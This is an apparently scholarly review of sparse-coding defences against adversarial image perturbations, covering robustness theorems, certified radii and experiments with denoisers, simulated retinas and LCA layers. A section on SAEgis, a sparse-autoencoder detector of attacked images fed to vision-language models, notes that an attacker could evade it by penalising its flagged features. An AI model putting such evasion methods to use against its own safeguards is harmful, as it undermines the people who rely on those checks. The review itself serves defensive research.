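Several groups have proved theorems about sparse representations that rule out any successful attack within a given perturbation budget. Each theorem rests on assumptions about the images, the dictionary and the classifier, and real images and networks often don't meet them.

### A linear classifier behind a sparsifying front end

The simplest result is for the front end that keeps only a picture's largest coefficients in a fixed set of patterns. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) places this front end before a linear classifier with the score w·x. The picture x has n pixels, and there are n patterns, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. The theory assumes that a clean picture is a combination of at most K patterns, so the front end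 returns it unchanged.

Without the front end, the best l-infinity attack moves the score by εmn, as before, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. As long as the perturbation e doesn't change which K patterns the front end keeps, only the part of e that those patterns can express gets through. If Pe is that part and Pw is the corresponding part of the weights w, the score moves by w·Pe, which equals Pw·e.

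A partial-knowledge attacker still uses the old perturbation, ε·sign(w). Each surviving pattern ψ then adds ε(ψ·w)(ψ·sign(w)) to the score. Marzi and colleagues treat the weights as independent random numbers with mean zero, equally likely to be positive or negative. When we multiply out the two brackets, the terms that pair different pixels average to zero, and the terms that pair a pixel with itself add up to m on average, because the squared entries of ψ sum to 1. Together, the K patterns move the score by about εmK, which is K/n of the original effect.

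A white-box attacker uses ε·sign(Pw) instead and moves the score by ε‖Pw‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. This is never more than

ε Σ |ψₖ·w| ‖ψₖ‖₁ (the sum runs over the K surviving patterns).

The last factor depends on how widely a pattern spreads. A pattern of length 1 that covers s pixels evenly has ‖ψ‖₁ = √s, so compact patterns limit the attacker more. If ‖ψ‖₁ grows no faster than log n, then with high probability the white-box effect is at most of order K times a power of log n.

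The 1,000-pixel classifier from earlier has random weights of ±0.01. With a budget of 8/255 and no front end, the attack moves its score by 0.31. If the front end keeps 20 patterns that cover 16 separate pixels each, the partial-knowledge attack moves the score by about 0.006 and the white-box attack by about 0.02. If each pattern spread over the whole picture instead, the white-box attack would move the score by about 0.035.

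All this holds only if the attack leaves the set of surviving patterns unchanged. An attacker can change any coefficient by at most εM, where M is the largest ‖ψ‖₁ of any pattern. The unused patterns start at zero, so none can displace a surviving pattern whose coefficient exceeds 2εM, or 0.25 in the example with compact patterns. If some of a picture's surviving patterns have weaker coefficients than that, the attacker may be able to replace them, and the theorem does not apply.

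The assumption of random weights is harder to accept. Training tends to put weight on the patterns that distinguish the classes, and the front end is likely to keep those patterns. In the extreme case where w is a linear combination of the kept patterns, Pw equals w and the front end weakens neither attack.

Marzi and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that separated the MNIST digits 3 and 7. They kept 2% of the coefficients, about 16 of 784, and retrained the classifier on the simplified digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

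| | No front end | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Partial-knowledge attack | 0% | 97.31% |
| White-box attack | 0% | 94.62% |

The white-box attack lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points, so most of the gain remained when the attacker knew about the front end. However, the attack was a single calculated step, which is the best possible attack only if the same patterns survive the front end afterwards. This was approximately true when the front end kept 2% of the coefficients. When it kept many more, the white-box attack did less damage than the partial-knowledge one, which is a sign that the attack failed. Marzi and colleagues explain that it was aimed at the wrong patterns and say that iterative attacks could easily do better there, but they report none.

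Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks. The ReLU, a common activation function, acts as a switch: it passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If no switch in the network flips, the raw scores are linear in the picture, and the earlier calculation applies to the difference between any two of them. They tested a four-layer network on all ten digits with a budget of 0.25, this time on the scale from 0 to 1. Under their white-box attack, accuracy was 8.87% without the front end and 84.04% with it. But a change of a quarter of the brightness range is likely to flip many switches, in which case the theory no longer applies. The attack also used the linear approximation at the clean picture without updating it, so PGD might well have found more errors.

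### Overlapping atoms and basis pursuit

Learned dictionaries are harder to analyse because their atoms overlap and often outnumber the pixels. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that sparsity alone does not make a code unique. For example, if three atoms of length 1 lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, the middle one is the sum of the other two, so a picture that matches it can be coded with either one active atom or two. A stability theorem therefore needs a condition on the dictionary as well as on the number of active atoms.

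The usual condition uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest overlap |φᵢ·φⱼ| between two different atoms of length 1. A dictionary whose atoms are all at right angles has μ = 0, and one with two identical atoms has μ = 1. The standard theorem concerns basis pursuit, which means minimising the sparse coding objective with the absolute-value penalty. It assumes that the clean picture is exactly Φa, with k active atoms, and that

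k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ).

If the perturbation has an l2 norm of at most ε and the penalty weight λ is 4ε, the attacked image has a unique code. This code uses only atoms that are active in a, and each coefficient is within 7.5ε of its true value. Any atom whose coefficient was larger than 7.5ε therefore stays active. For convolutional dictionaries, k counts only the atoms active around one location, and ε limits the perturbation within one patch.

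The condition on k is strict. It allows at most three active atoms when μ = 0.1, and none once μ reaches 0.5. The earlier example of two atoms with an overlap of 0.6 fails the condition, but its code was stable under small changes, so a code can be stable even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Extra atoms make low coherence harder to achieve. By the Welch bound, p atoms in d dimensions have a coherence of at least √((p − d)/(d(p − 1))). For 128 atoms on patches of 64 pixels, that is 0.089, so even the best possible dictionary of this size allows only four active atoms. Learned dictionaries usually have much higher coherence, because they contain near-copies such as the same edge shifted by a pixel. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, warn that coherence conditions may become prohibitive for convolutional dictionaries. Szeghy,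 Aslan and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, however, consider low coherence easier to maintain in convolutional designs.

Szeghy and colleagues extended the theorem to atoms that switch on and off in groups. They state that their experiments, on artificial signals and on MNIST, fall outside the theory. They built the artificial signals in 100 dimensions from 300 known atoms, with eight groups of four active in each signal, or 32 atoms in total. By the Welch bound, the coherence of such a dictionary is at least 0.082, so their condition could cover at most six active atoms. Without any attack, the group method found the exact combination of groups for 48.8% of the signals, and ordinary basis pursuit never found it.

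### Several layers

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, applied the theory to deep networks by coding the picture in one dictionary, coding the resulting coefficients in a second dictionary, and so on. Every layer has to meet the coherence condition, and the error left by one layer is the perturbation that enters the next. The bound on this error grows at each layer by a factor of 7.5 times the square root of the number of active coefficients in a patch. With four active coefficients the factor is 15, so after three layers the bound is 3,375 times the original perturbation. Szeghy and colleagues reduce the constant from 7.5 to 6, but the bound after three layers is still 1,728 times the original perturbation. They also prove stability for a version that avoids this accumulation by solving all the layers together, but the combined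 dictionary has to meet the coherence condition.

In an ordinary network, a convolutional layer followed by a ReLU amounts to a crude search for a sparse code. It matches every atom with the input once and applies a threshold, without competition between atoms. Romano and colleagues prove a stability theorem for this method too, but its condition depends on the ratio of the smallest active coefficient to the largest. If μ = 0.054 and this ratio is 0.1, the condition allows only one active atom, even without a perturbation, while the condition for basis pursuit allows six.

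They conclude from this that basis pursuit is more robust than thresholding. The theorems don't establish that, because each gives only a sufficient condition, and a method may be stable far beyond the proved range. The conditions can even favour thresholding. If all the active coefficients are equal and the perturbation is negligible, the condition for thresholding allows nine atoms, while the one for basis pursuit still allows six. Romano and colleagues did find basis pursuit more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they used the one-step attack. They also say that the theoretical assumptions do not hold on these datasets, because nobody knows the true dictionary behind real pictures.

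### From a stable code to a stable decision

An attack can change the label without changing which atoms are active. In the earlier example with two atoms, the clean code was (0.8, 0). Adding 0.1 times atom 2 to the picture raises the first coefficient to 0.86 and leaves the second at zero, so atom 1 is still the only active atom. A classifier that separates two classes at a first coefficient of 0.85 would then give a different label. An atom may also switch on or off without changing the label if the classifier gives it little weight.

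Whether the predicted class can change depends on how far the code moves compared with the classifier's margin, the lead of the winning class over the next. If k coefficients each move by up to 7.5ε, the whole code moves by up to 7.5ε√k, and the score of a linear classifier with weights w can change by up to 7.5ε√k‖w‖. With six active atoms, the margin would have to exceed about 18ε‖w‖. Romano and colleagues therefore add a separate condition on the margin to each of their theorems. The sparse coding objective does not use the labels, so nothing in it makes the margin large.

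### The encoder gap

Sulam and colleagues dropped the assumption that a known dictionary generated the picture. They used the encoder gap instead, which is computable for a given picture and dictionary. Let r = x − Φa be the part of the picture that the code does not reproduce. At the minimum of the objective, every active atom satisfies |φᵢ·r| = λ, and every inactive one satisfies |φᵢ·r| ≤ λ. The difference λ − |φᵢ·r| measures how far an atom is from switching on. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)th smallest of these differences, so all but s of the atoms are at least τₛ away from switching on.

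Adding a perturbation v with an l2 length of at most ν to the picture changes φᵢ·r directly by at most ν, since the atom has length 1. It also changes the reconstruction Φa, but Sulam and colleagues prove that the reconstruction never moves further than the picture did, so this adds at most another ν. If τₛ is greater than 2ν, the atoms outside the chosen s therefore stay off, though the chosen atoms may still switch on or off.

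In the two-atom example, the remainder is 0.2 times atom 1. Its inner product with atom 2 is 0.12, so with λ = 0.2 and s = 1 the gap is 0.08. The theorem guarantees that atom 2 stays off for any perturbation shorter than 0.04. The true limit is higher, at 0.1, and is reached when the perturbation is at right angles to atom 1.

Since both codes use only the same s atoms, the distance between them is at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ). The constant ηₛ measures how much the dictionary can distort the length of a code with s active atoms. Combining this with the margin ρ gives the certificate. The label cannot change as long as

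ν ≤ min{ τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c },

where c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The first term protects the code and the second protects the decision. Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable, so in practice one replaces it with an upper bound based on the overlaps between atoms, and picks whichever s gives the largest radius.

No gap can exceed λ, so no certified radius can exceed λ/2. A larger λ raises this limit but makes the code cruder, and a larger s widens the gap but increases ηₛ. On MNIST, Sulam and colleagues used λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits the l2 radii to 0.10 and 0.15. An l-infinity attack that changes all 784 pixels by ε has an l2 length of 28ε, so even a radius of 0.15 covers such attacks only up to an ε of about 0.005 in the same units.

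Within those limits, the system correctly classified and certified a share of digits comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. The sparse coding certificate takes far less computation and holds with certainty. But the test covered only 200 digits. The dictionary had 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so it was far from overcomplete, and training pushed the atoms towards right angles to one another. Sulam and colleagues also measured positive gaps on CIFAR-10 photographs, but they computed certified accuracy on real pictures only for MNIST.

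The certificate applies to the exact minimum of the objective. In the experiments, an iterative program first identified the active atoms, and a direct calculation then gave their exact coefficients. Certifying an LCA that stops before it settles would need a separate argument.

A second theorem by Sulam and colleagues limits how much the average loss under attack can differ between the training pictures and new ones. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term is b√((d + 1)p/m), where b is the largest possible loss, d the number of pixels, p the number of atoms and m the number of training pictures. With 256 atoms and MNIST's 60,000 training digits, this term is about 1.8b. The difference never exceeds b, so the bound gives no information at this scale.

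### Sparse principal components

Another way to use sparsity is to fix in advance which pixels the classifier may use. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, called components, in which a set of pictures varies most, and describes each picture by its position along them. In ordinary PCA, each component uses nearly all the pixels. Sparse PCA sets most of the pixel weights in each component to zero. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, kept about 5% of the weights, so each component used 39 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

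If a linear classifier with weights u follows the projection W, the whole system is linear, with combined weights Wᵀu. For two classes, the certified radii are

ρ/‖Wᵀu‖₁ for l-infinity attacks and ρ/‖Wᵀu‖₂ for l2 attacks.

These are the distances from the picture to the dividing line for any linear classifier. With more classes, the same calculation applies to each rival class, and the picture's radius is the smallest of the results. The absolute values of the 1,000-pixel classifier's weights sum to 10, so a picture with a score of 0.2 has an l-infinity radius of 0.02. The attack succeeded because its budget of 0.031 was larger than this radius.

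Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity increases the radius by shrinking the norm in the denominator. This is plausible for l-infinity attacks. If a component of length 1 uses 39 pixels, its absolute weights sum to at most √39, or about 6.2, compared with at most 28 if it uses all 784. The argument is weaker for l2 attacks. By their definitions, ordinary PCA has components of length 1 at right angles to one another, which gives W the smallest possible l2 operator norm for components of that length. Sparse components need not be at right angles, so they can only match or exceed that norm. The radius also depends on the margin. Halving every weight halves both the norm and the margin, so the radius stays the same. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee a larger margin.

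The bound for a non-linear classifier is looser. If the classifier's output never moves more than L times as far as its input, an attack moves the output by at most Lε times the operator norm of W. L must hold even at the steepest point in the classifier's input space, so the bound can greatly overstate the effect of an attack on a given picture. L may also change with sparsity, because a separate classifier is trained for each projection.

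Their experiments used such a non-linear classifier, a small network with two hidden layers, and measured its accuracy under attack but did not compute certified radii. On MNIST, a one-step attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while sparse PCA kept it above 95%. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better under 40-step PGD, and slightly better under Square Attack. The projection is linear, so unlike rounding, it does not hide the gradient. The only other dataset was grey-scale pictures of aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The experiments did not compare sparse PCA with adversarial training.

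## Experiments in which the attack ignored the defence

Much of the early optimism about front-end defences came from tests using transferred and partial-knowledge attacks. The defences often recovered most of the accuracy that the undefended classifier had lost, but these attacks were not designed to defeat them.

### Faces and a deep sparse coding model

Springer and colleagues tested a deep sparse coding model on distinguishing photographs of the actress Halle Berry from photographs of other people. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, in colour, and the test set had 75 of each kind. The model stacks several LCA layers, and each layer reconstructs the one below. It had learned to reconstruct faces together with pictures of the person's written name. A linear classifier predicted the class from the 512 units of the top layer. One of these units responded so strongly to Berry that a threshold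 on its output alone gave nearly 85% accuracy.

For comparison, they trained five ordinary networks on the same task. An iterated version of the one-step attack reduced the accuracy of DenseNet121, one of the five, to zero. The same images also lowered the accuracy of the other four much more than random noise of equal strength did, but the sparse coding model lost almost no accuracy.

Springer and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the dictionary learns to reconstruct faces in general, so the classifier depends less on quirks that happen to separate the two classes. The other extends their argument about attractor basins to include feedback between the stacked layers. Each layer reconstructs the one below and pushes it towards that reconstruction. If a patch excites both cat-like and dog-like units, and a "dog" unit higher up becomes active, the feedback suppresses the cat-like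 units. A perturbation would then have to overturn a consistent interpretation of the whole picture to change the outcome.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or rule out simpler ones. All five ordinary networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which probably helped perturbations transfer between them. The sparse coding model did not share their design or starting weights. Blurring also hardly affected that model, although it lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy. The sparse coding model may not have used fine detail, which contained most of the perturbation.

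Springer and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved each network's last hidden layer, relative to the layer's normal variation. The shift was 0.05 for the sparse coding model and between 0.44 and 0.68 for three of the ordinary networks. For the fourth, InceptionV3, it was only 0.08, the same as under random noise. Yet the attack reduced that network's accuracy far more than the noise did. A small shift is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the direction of the shift also affects accuracy.

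They did not run a direct gradient attack, but they estimated the model's gradient by changing single pixels and combining the effects. The resulting perturbations fooled the model. They report neither the success rate nor the perturbation size, so we know that an attacker can leave the basins but not how difficult it is. They limit their claim to transferred attacks.

### Single pixels and a simulated retina

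In *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) used one LCA layer with 112 atoms as a front end for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They ran the layer in software and on Loihi, an Intel chip built from artificial spiking neurons. Their attack used an evolutionary search against the classifier without the LCA layer, a ResNet, to choose one or three pixels in each picture, which it could change by any amount. On 1,000 pictures that the ResNet had labelled correctly, changing one pixel reduced its accuracy to 67.5%, and changing three reduced it to 27.6%.

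The software version of the front end raised these figures to at most 83.2% and 72.8%. A slight blur did better, at 86.5% and 78.9%. An isolated odd pixel probably resembles none of the learned atoms, so a sparse code leaves it out, but averaging the pixel with its neighbours works just as well.

Kim and colleagues still preferred sparse coding, because it altered the pictures less for each point of accuracy gained. However, they measured the alteration from the attacked picture, so a front end scores well if it leaves the picture, including the perturbation, unchanged. Their better argument is that sparse coding is less sensitive to its settings. Widening the blur by a third cut its gain on the one-pixel attack from 19.0 points to 5.0, whereas the LCA's accuracy hardly changed when they varied λ enough to reduce the share of active units from 24.65% to 2.83%. A defender who doesn't know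 which attack to expect would value that stability. They left out gradient attacks because, they said, these often make CIFAR-sized pictures unrecognisable, but perturbations within the usual budget of 8/255 do not.

*Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, a later study by Kim, Rego and colleagues, did use PGD, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but the attack used only the ResNet50 classifier, without the defence in front of it. The defence begins with a simulated retina. Some of its cells respond to light above mid-grey and others to light below it, neighbouring cells inhibit one another, and the output cells fire noisy spikes. The model adds up the spikes over 128 milliseconds and multiplies the picture by the result, which strengthens edges. Sparse coding (LCA) layers then clean the picture, with or without feedback from higher layers, before the ResNet50 classifies it.

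| Front end | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, partial-knowledge PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 45.9% | 23.5% |
| Smoothing that preserves edges | 40.8% | 25.3% |
| Retina | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina, sparse coding and feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% |

The retina accounts for 20.7 of the 26.2 points gained, and sparse coding adds 5.2. Feedback, which Springer and colleagues had considered very important, adds 0.3 points, or three pictures in 1,000. Kim and colleagues accept that its effect on ImageNet was not significant. They also conclude that the model's output is "inherently immune to adversarial examples", which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 48.8% to 35.4% under an attack that ignored both the retina and the sparse code. They don't state the perturbation budget, so nobody can compare these figures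 with other results. But they present the work as a case for studying biological vision, not as a complete defence.

### Small dictionaries for groups of pictures

In *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018) reported the highest accuracies for sparse coding. A small dictionary describes photographs poorly, but a large one includes fine patterns that can reproduce the perturbation. The team therefore sorted the training pictures into groups, four for CIFAR-10, and learned a separate dictionary of 64 small filters for each. A denoising autoencoder picks the group for a new picture, the front end reconstructs the picture from that group's dictionary, and a classifier retrained on such reconstructions labels it.

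The dilemma appeared in their experiments, where adding filters raised accuracy on clean pictures and lowered it on attacked ones. Steunou and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the number of components in sparse PCA, and their white-box attacks took the projection into account.

Sun and colleagues limited most perturbations to 4% of the image's l2 norm. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 92.98% to 9.36%. With the front end and the retrained classifier, accuracy was 90.11% on clean images and 89.04% on attacked ones. On ImageNet, with perturbations averaging 6% of the image's norm, accuracy under the same attack was 1.9% without the defence and 67.7% with it.

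Part of this gain came from changing the classifier. The adversarial images had been made using the original network, so they were a transferred attack against the retrained one. When Sun and colleagues put the front end before the original network, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 79.06%, ten points lower than with the retrained classifier. The retrained classifier had an advantage even without an attack, because it had been trained on reconstructed images. The difference was much larger for MagNet, an autoencoder defence included for comparison, which reached 85.94% with a retrained classifier and 48.45% with the original. If a table reports only the retrained version, readers may therefore attribute protection to the front end that came largely from changing the classifier.

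Sun and colleagues give two reasons why their method resists gradient attacks. The filters are smooth and leave out fine-grained perturbations, and the front end's gradient is hard to obtain. The second reason is gradient masking, which they tested with BPDA. Accuracy fell to 1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, it was 42%, but the version tested also used adversarial training, so we cannot tell how much sparse coding contributed.

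The front end removes what its dictionary cannot represent. In another test, they therefore made a perturbation that the dictionary could represent, by perturbing the sparse coefficients and building the attacked image from them. A single gradient step of this kind, with a stated size of 0.04, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 25.15%. A one-step pixel attack of the same stated size, computed without the front end, had reduced it only to 87.15%.

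### Denoisers, with and without an informed attacker

Gu and Rigazio reported both the success and the failure of denoising autoencoders in the same early paper. They also found that an autoencoder could correct perturbations made for networks that were not used in its training. An autoencoder trained on attacks against a small fully connected network reduced a convolutional network's errors from 100% to 7.7%, so perturbations for different networks evidently had much in common.

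Gu and Rigazio concluded that a separately trained front end was the wrong approach. They instead trained the classifier itself with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in its input. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, this raised the average distortion an attack needed from 0.084 to 0.107, whereas putting an autoencoder in front had lowered it to 0.049. The attack still fooled the penalised network on every digit.

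Four years later, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, cited this work but wrote that it had not explored adversarial attacks. They tested a denoising autoencoder on MNIST, both alone and followed by a second autoencoder that compressed the digit. One attacker knew the classifier's architecture and training data, and the other knew only the training data and used a different architecture. Neither attacker knew about the autoencoders. Sahay and colleagues did not test the white-box case because they thought an attacker was highly unlikely to have so much information.

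The figures below are averages over one-step attacks with l-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.5.

| Attacker's network | No front end | Denoiser | Denoiser and compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 13.76% | 95.55% | 96.27% |
| Different architecture | 18.54% | 78.37% | 79.88% |

The attacker who knew less did less damage to the bare classifier but more to the defended one, probably because Sahay and colleagues had trained the denoiser on one-step perturbations computed with the first architecture. Those perturbations were almost exactly the attack in the first row. Against a slightly different attack of the same simple kind, accuracy was 17 points lower.

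They also report that the denoiser worked over the whole range of budgets, up to the one at which no classifier can do better than chance. High accuracy at that budget shows that the one-step attack fell far short of the worst case.

*Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021), a later paper by the same three researchers, includes the missing test. It compares attacks on the bare classifier with attacks on the front end and classifier together. It uses three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The figures here are for the denoiser alone under 60 steps of PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25.

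| Dataset | No front end | Denoiser, attack ignores it | Denoiser, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.42% | 97.95% | 53.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.85% | 81.65% | 63.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.47% | 85.92% | 57.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the denoiser appeared to add 46 points, of which about 18 remained when the attack took the denoiser into account. On Fashion-MNIST, about 8 of 26 points remained, and both remaining gains are upper limits. On MNIST, the attack barely affected the undefended classifier, but its adaptive version made the defended system misread nearly half of the digits. The denoiser had created a new weakness, an effect Gu and Rigazio had found seven years earlier.

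The difference was larger for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 87.80% when the attack ignored the denoiser and 7.35% when it took the denoiser into account. However, this attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size. The lower accuracy shows that some perturbations fool the classifier even with the denoiser, but without their sizes we can't tell whether they are as small as those that fool the classifier alone.

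Mahfuz and colleagues concede that each of their defences fails against an attacker who knows it. They suggest keeping several defences and choosing one, or none, at random for each image, because an attack designed for one usually fails on another. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence had 89.83% accuracy under the adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack designed for the denoiser.

An attacker can respond by averaging the gradients of all the options, as in EOT. Mahfuz and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST with five options, including no defence. Average accuracy was 79.85% under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only about 28% under DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. An attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture should not fail on four pictures out of five, so the higher figure probably means that the attack's search failed.

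### Detecting attacked pictures in vision-language models

Some recent tests still use attacks that ignore the defence. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, introduces SAEgis, which flags adversarial images given to models that answer questions about pictures, but does not clean them. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity with a few active features, here 64 out of 32,768. Unlike an LCA, a sparse autoencoder computes its code in one pass, without competition between units over time.

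To build the detector, the researchers inserted sparse autoencoders into the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B and trained them to reconstruct its activity. They then compared 800 clean pictures with 100 attacked ones and selected the 256 features that responded most to the attacks. SAEgis counts how many of these features a new picture activates, and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold set to flag about 2% of clean pictures.

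A version that combines three layers caught 97.0% of attacked pictures on average when the test used the same dataset and attack as the feature selection, and 96.2% when the dataset changed. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures. A simpler detector that used the model's full activity did slightly better on familiar data, but it raised many more false alarms when the dataset changed, so sparsity seems to help in that case.

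All three attacks in these tests came from earlier work on fooling vision-language models, and none took the SAEgis detector into account. When the researchers used a single late layer and selected its features with the oldest attack, SAEgis caught only 28% to 58% of the images from the two newer attacks, compared with 79% to 95% when they selected features with the newer attacks. Adding two earlier layers raised the lower figures to between 90% and 99%.

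The newer attacks happened to avoid many of the late layer's features. An attacker who knew the list of features could avoid them deliberately by adding a penalty to the loss for activating them. These experiments don't show how well the three-layer version would withstand such an attack.

*SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector for adversarial patches, which are small regions of a picture that the attacker may alter freely. Its experiments include an attack whose loss takes the detector into account. As the patches became harder to detect, their success at fooling the network fell even faster, which is a good result for the detector. Although the patches were not optimised against two rival detectors, Jedi and Themis, they reduced those detectors' detection rates well below the rates their developers had reported for adaptive attacks.

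### Why the perturbations were so easy to remove

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attack that most damaged the undefended network was among the easiest to counter. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack of relative length 0.08 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 58.16%, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 9.36%. With the front end and the retrained classifier, accuracy was 85.67% under the one-step attack and 89.04% under Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the change to each image, so its images tend to lie just across the classifier's decision boundary, and a slight disturbance can push them back.

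Suppose the 1,000-pixel linear classifier gives a picture a score of 0.2, and a minimal attack lowers it to −0.01. A front end that cancels about 5% of the perturbation's effect restores the correct label. If the attacker uses the full budget of 8/255 instead, the score falls to −0.11, and the front end has to cancel about 36%. To make this change, the attacker only needs to know that there may be a front end, not how it works.

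The experiments show that many existing perturbations depend on the details of one network, and that a modest change to the image or the classifier removes much of their effect. Such a change helps against an attacker who reuses old adversarial images and cannot query the defended system. The experiments are not evidence that all other perturbations within the budget would fail. Springer and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio, Sun and colleagues, and Mahfuz and colleagues all searched for new perturbations that took their defences into account, and all found some.

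Testing with an attack that ignores the defence is more informative when the defence fails. In the retina study, JPEG compression at quality 75 raised accuracy under attack only from 9.5% to 12.4%, a gain small enough to reject it as a defence without running an adaptive attack.

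## Sparse coding attacked by its own authors

Three groups have published gradient attacks on their own sparse coding systems, and included the sparse code in the attack's calculations. One also offers a geometric theory of how sparse coding changes an attack.

### Iso-response surfaces

Paiton and colleagues consider all the pictures that produce the same output from a single unit. These pictures form a surface in the space of pixel values, called the unit's iso-response surface. The output doesn't change along this surface, so a gradient attack on the unit moves at right angles to it, and the surface's shape determines the attack's direction.

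An ordinary unit applies a fixed function, such as a ReLU, to a weighted sum of the pixel values, so its iso-response surfaces are flat and perpendicular to its weight vector. Whatever the starting image, an attack that raises the output moves the image parallel to the weight vector, adding more of the unit's pattern and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

In an LCA the other active units also affect the output, so the surfaces can bend. The earlier example with two atoms shows how. Let atom 1 point in the direction (1, 0) and atom 2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so that their overlap is 0.6, and keep λ = 0.2. While unit 1 is active, its output for a picture at (x, y) is

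a₁ = x − 0.2 if y is at most 0.1,

a₁ = x − 0.125 − 0.75y if y is greater than 0.1.

Unit 2 is active only in the second case. When it is inactive, the surface is a vertical line, as for an ordinary unit. When it is active, it inhibits unit 1, so x has to rise by 0.75 for every increase of 1 in y to keep a₁ the same, and the line tilts away from the origin.

A picture at (1, 0.5) has the code (0.5, 0.5). An attack that raises the first coefficient moves the picture in the direction (0.8, −0.6). After a distance of 0.67, the picture reaches (1.53, 0.1), and its angle to atom 1 has fallen from 27° to 4°. Unit 2 switches off there, and the attack then moves the picture along atom 1. An attack of length 0.67 on an ordinary unit with the same weights would end at (1.67, 0.5), 17° from atom 1.

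This is the geometric basis for Paiton and colleagues' claim that a perturbation has to resemble a unit's preferred feature. An attack on an LCA unit has to move towards that feature and then along it.

However, the argument is about the perturbation's direction, not its size. In the example, the attack raised the LCA unit's output by 0.83, while an attack of equal length raised the ordinary unit's output by only 0.67. Competition made the LCA unit more sensitive to the best-chosen perturbation, because the attack both strengthened atom 1 and silenced the unit that inhibited it. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't directly address size. They believe the bent surfaces force an attack to make larger changes, but rely on experiments to show it.

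They also measured how often the surfaces bend in networks trained on 256-pixel patches of natural images. For each of 100 units, they took 600 flat slices through pixel space and presented 900 images from each slice, or 54 million images for each dictionary size. The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all the slices relevant to natural images, and bent more when the dictionary had more atoms. The LCA units were also more selective than linear units with identical weights. Out of 100,000 natural patches, fewer drove an LCA unit to half its maximum output, and those that did looked more like the unit's atom.

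### Attacks run to 90% confidence

To test whether an attack has to change the picture more, Paiton and colleagues trained pairs of networks on MNIST and on cropped, grey-scale CIFAR-10 pictures. One network in each pair had an LCA as its first layer, which learned its dictionary without labels, and the other had an ordinary first layer. The two had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. The researchers also matched how well each network's confidence reflected its chance of being right.

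The attack chose a wrong label at random and followed the gradient of the complete network until the network gave that label 90% confidence. The perturbation could be any size as long as the pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. The result for each of 10,000 test pictures was the mean squared difference between the original and attacked versions.

In all but one comparison, the attack had to change the picture more when the network had an LCA layer. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller with a deeper classifier behind the LCA. On MNIST the perturbations also looked more like the target digit, as the theory predicts. In one example, a 1 altered to make the network classify it as a 3 also began to look like a 3 to a person. On CIFAR-10 it was unclear whether the perturbations were related to the target class.

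Paiton and colleagues had expected the advantage to shrink. Their geometric analysis covers an attack on one unit, but a classifier combines many, and an attacker may be able to change the label without raising any one unit's activation much. They therefore argue for several layers with competition instead of one.

This is better evidence than a transferred attack would give, because the attack used the gradient of the whole system. But the result measures the distance to a confident mistake, and the label changes before that point. Suppose two networks, each with two classes, both change their label once a picture has moved a distance of 1. To reach 90% confidence, the log-odds of the wrong label must then rise from 0 to about 2.2. If they rise by 2.2 per unit of distance in the first network, the attack stops at a distance of 2. If they rise by 1.1 in the second, it stops at 3, so the second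 network looks more robust even though both start making mistakes at the same distance.

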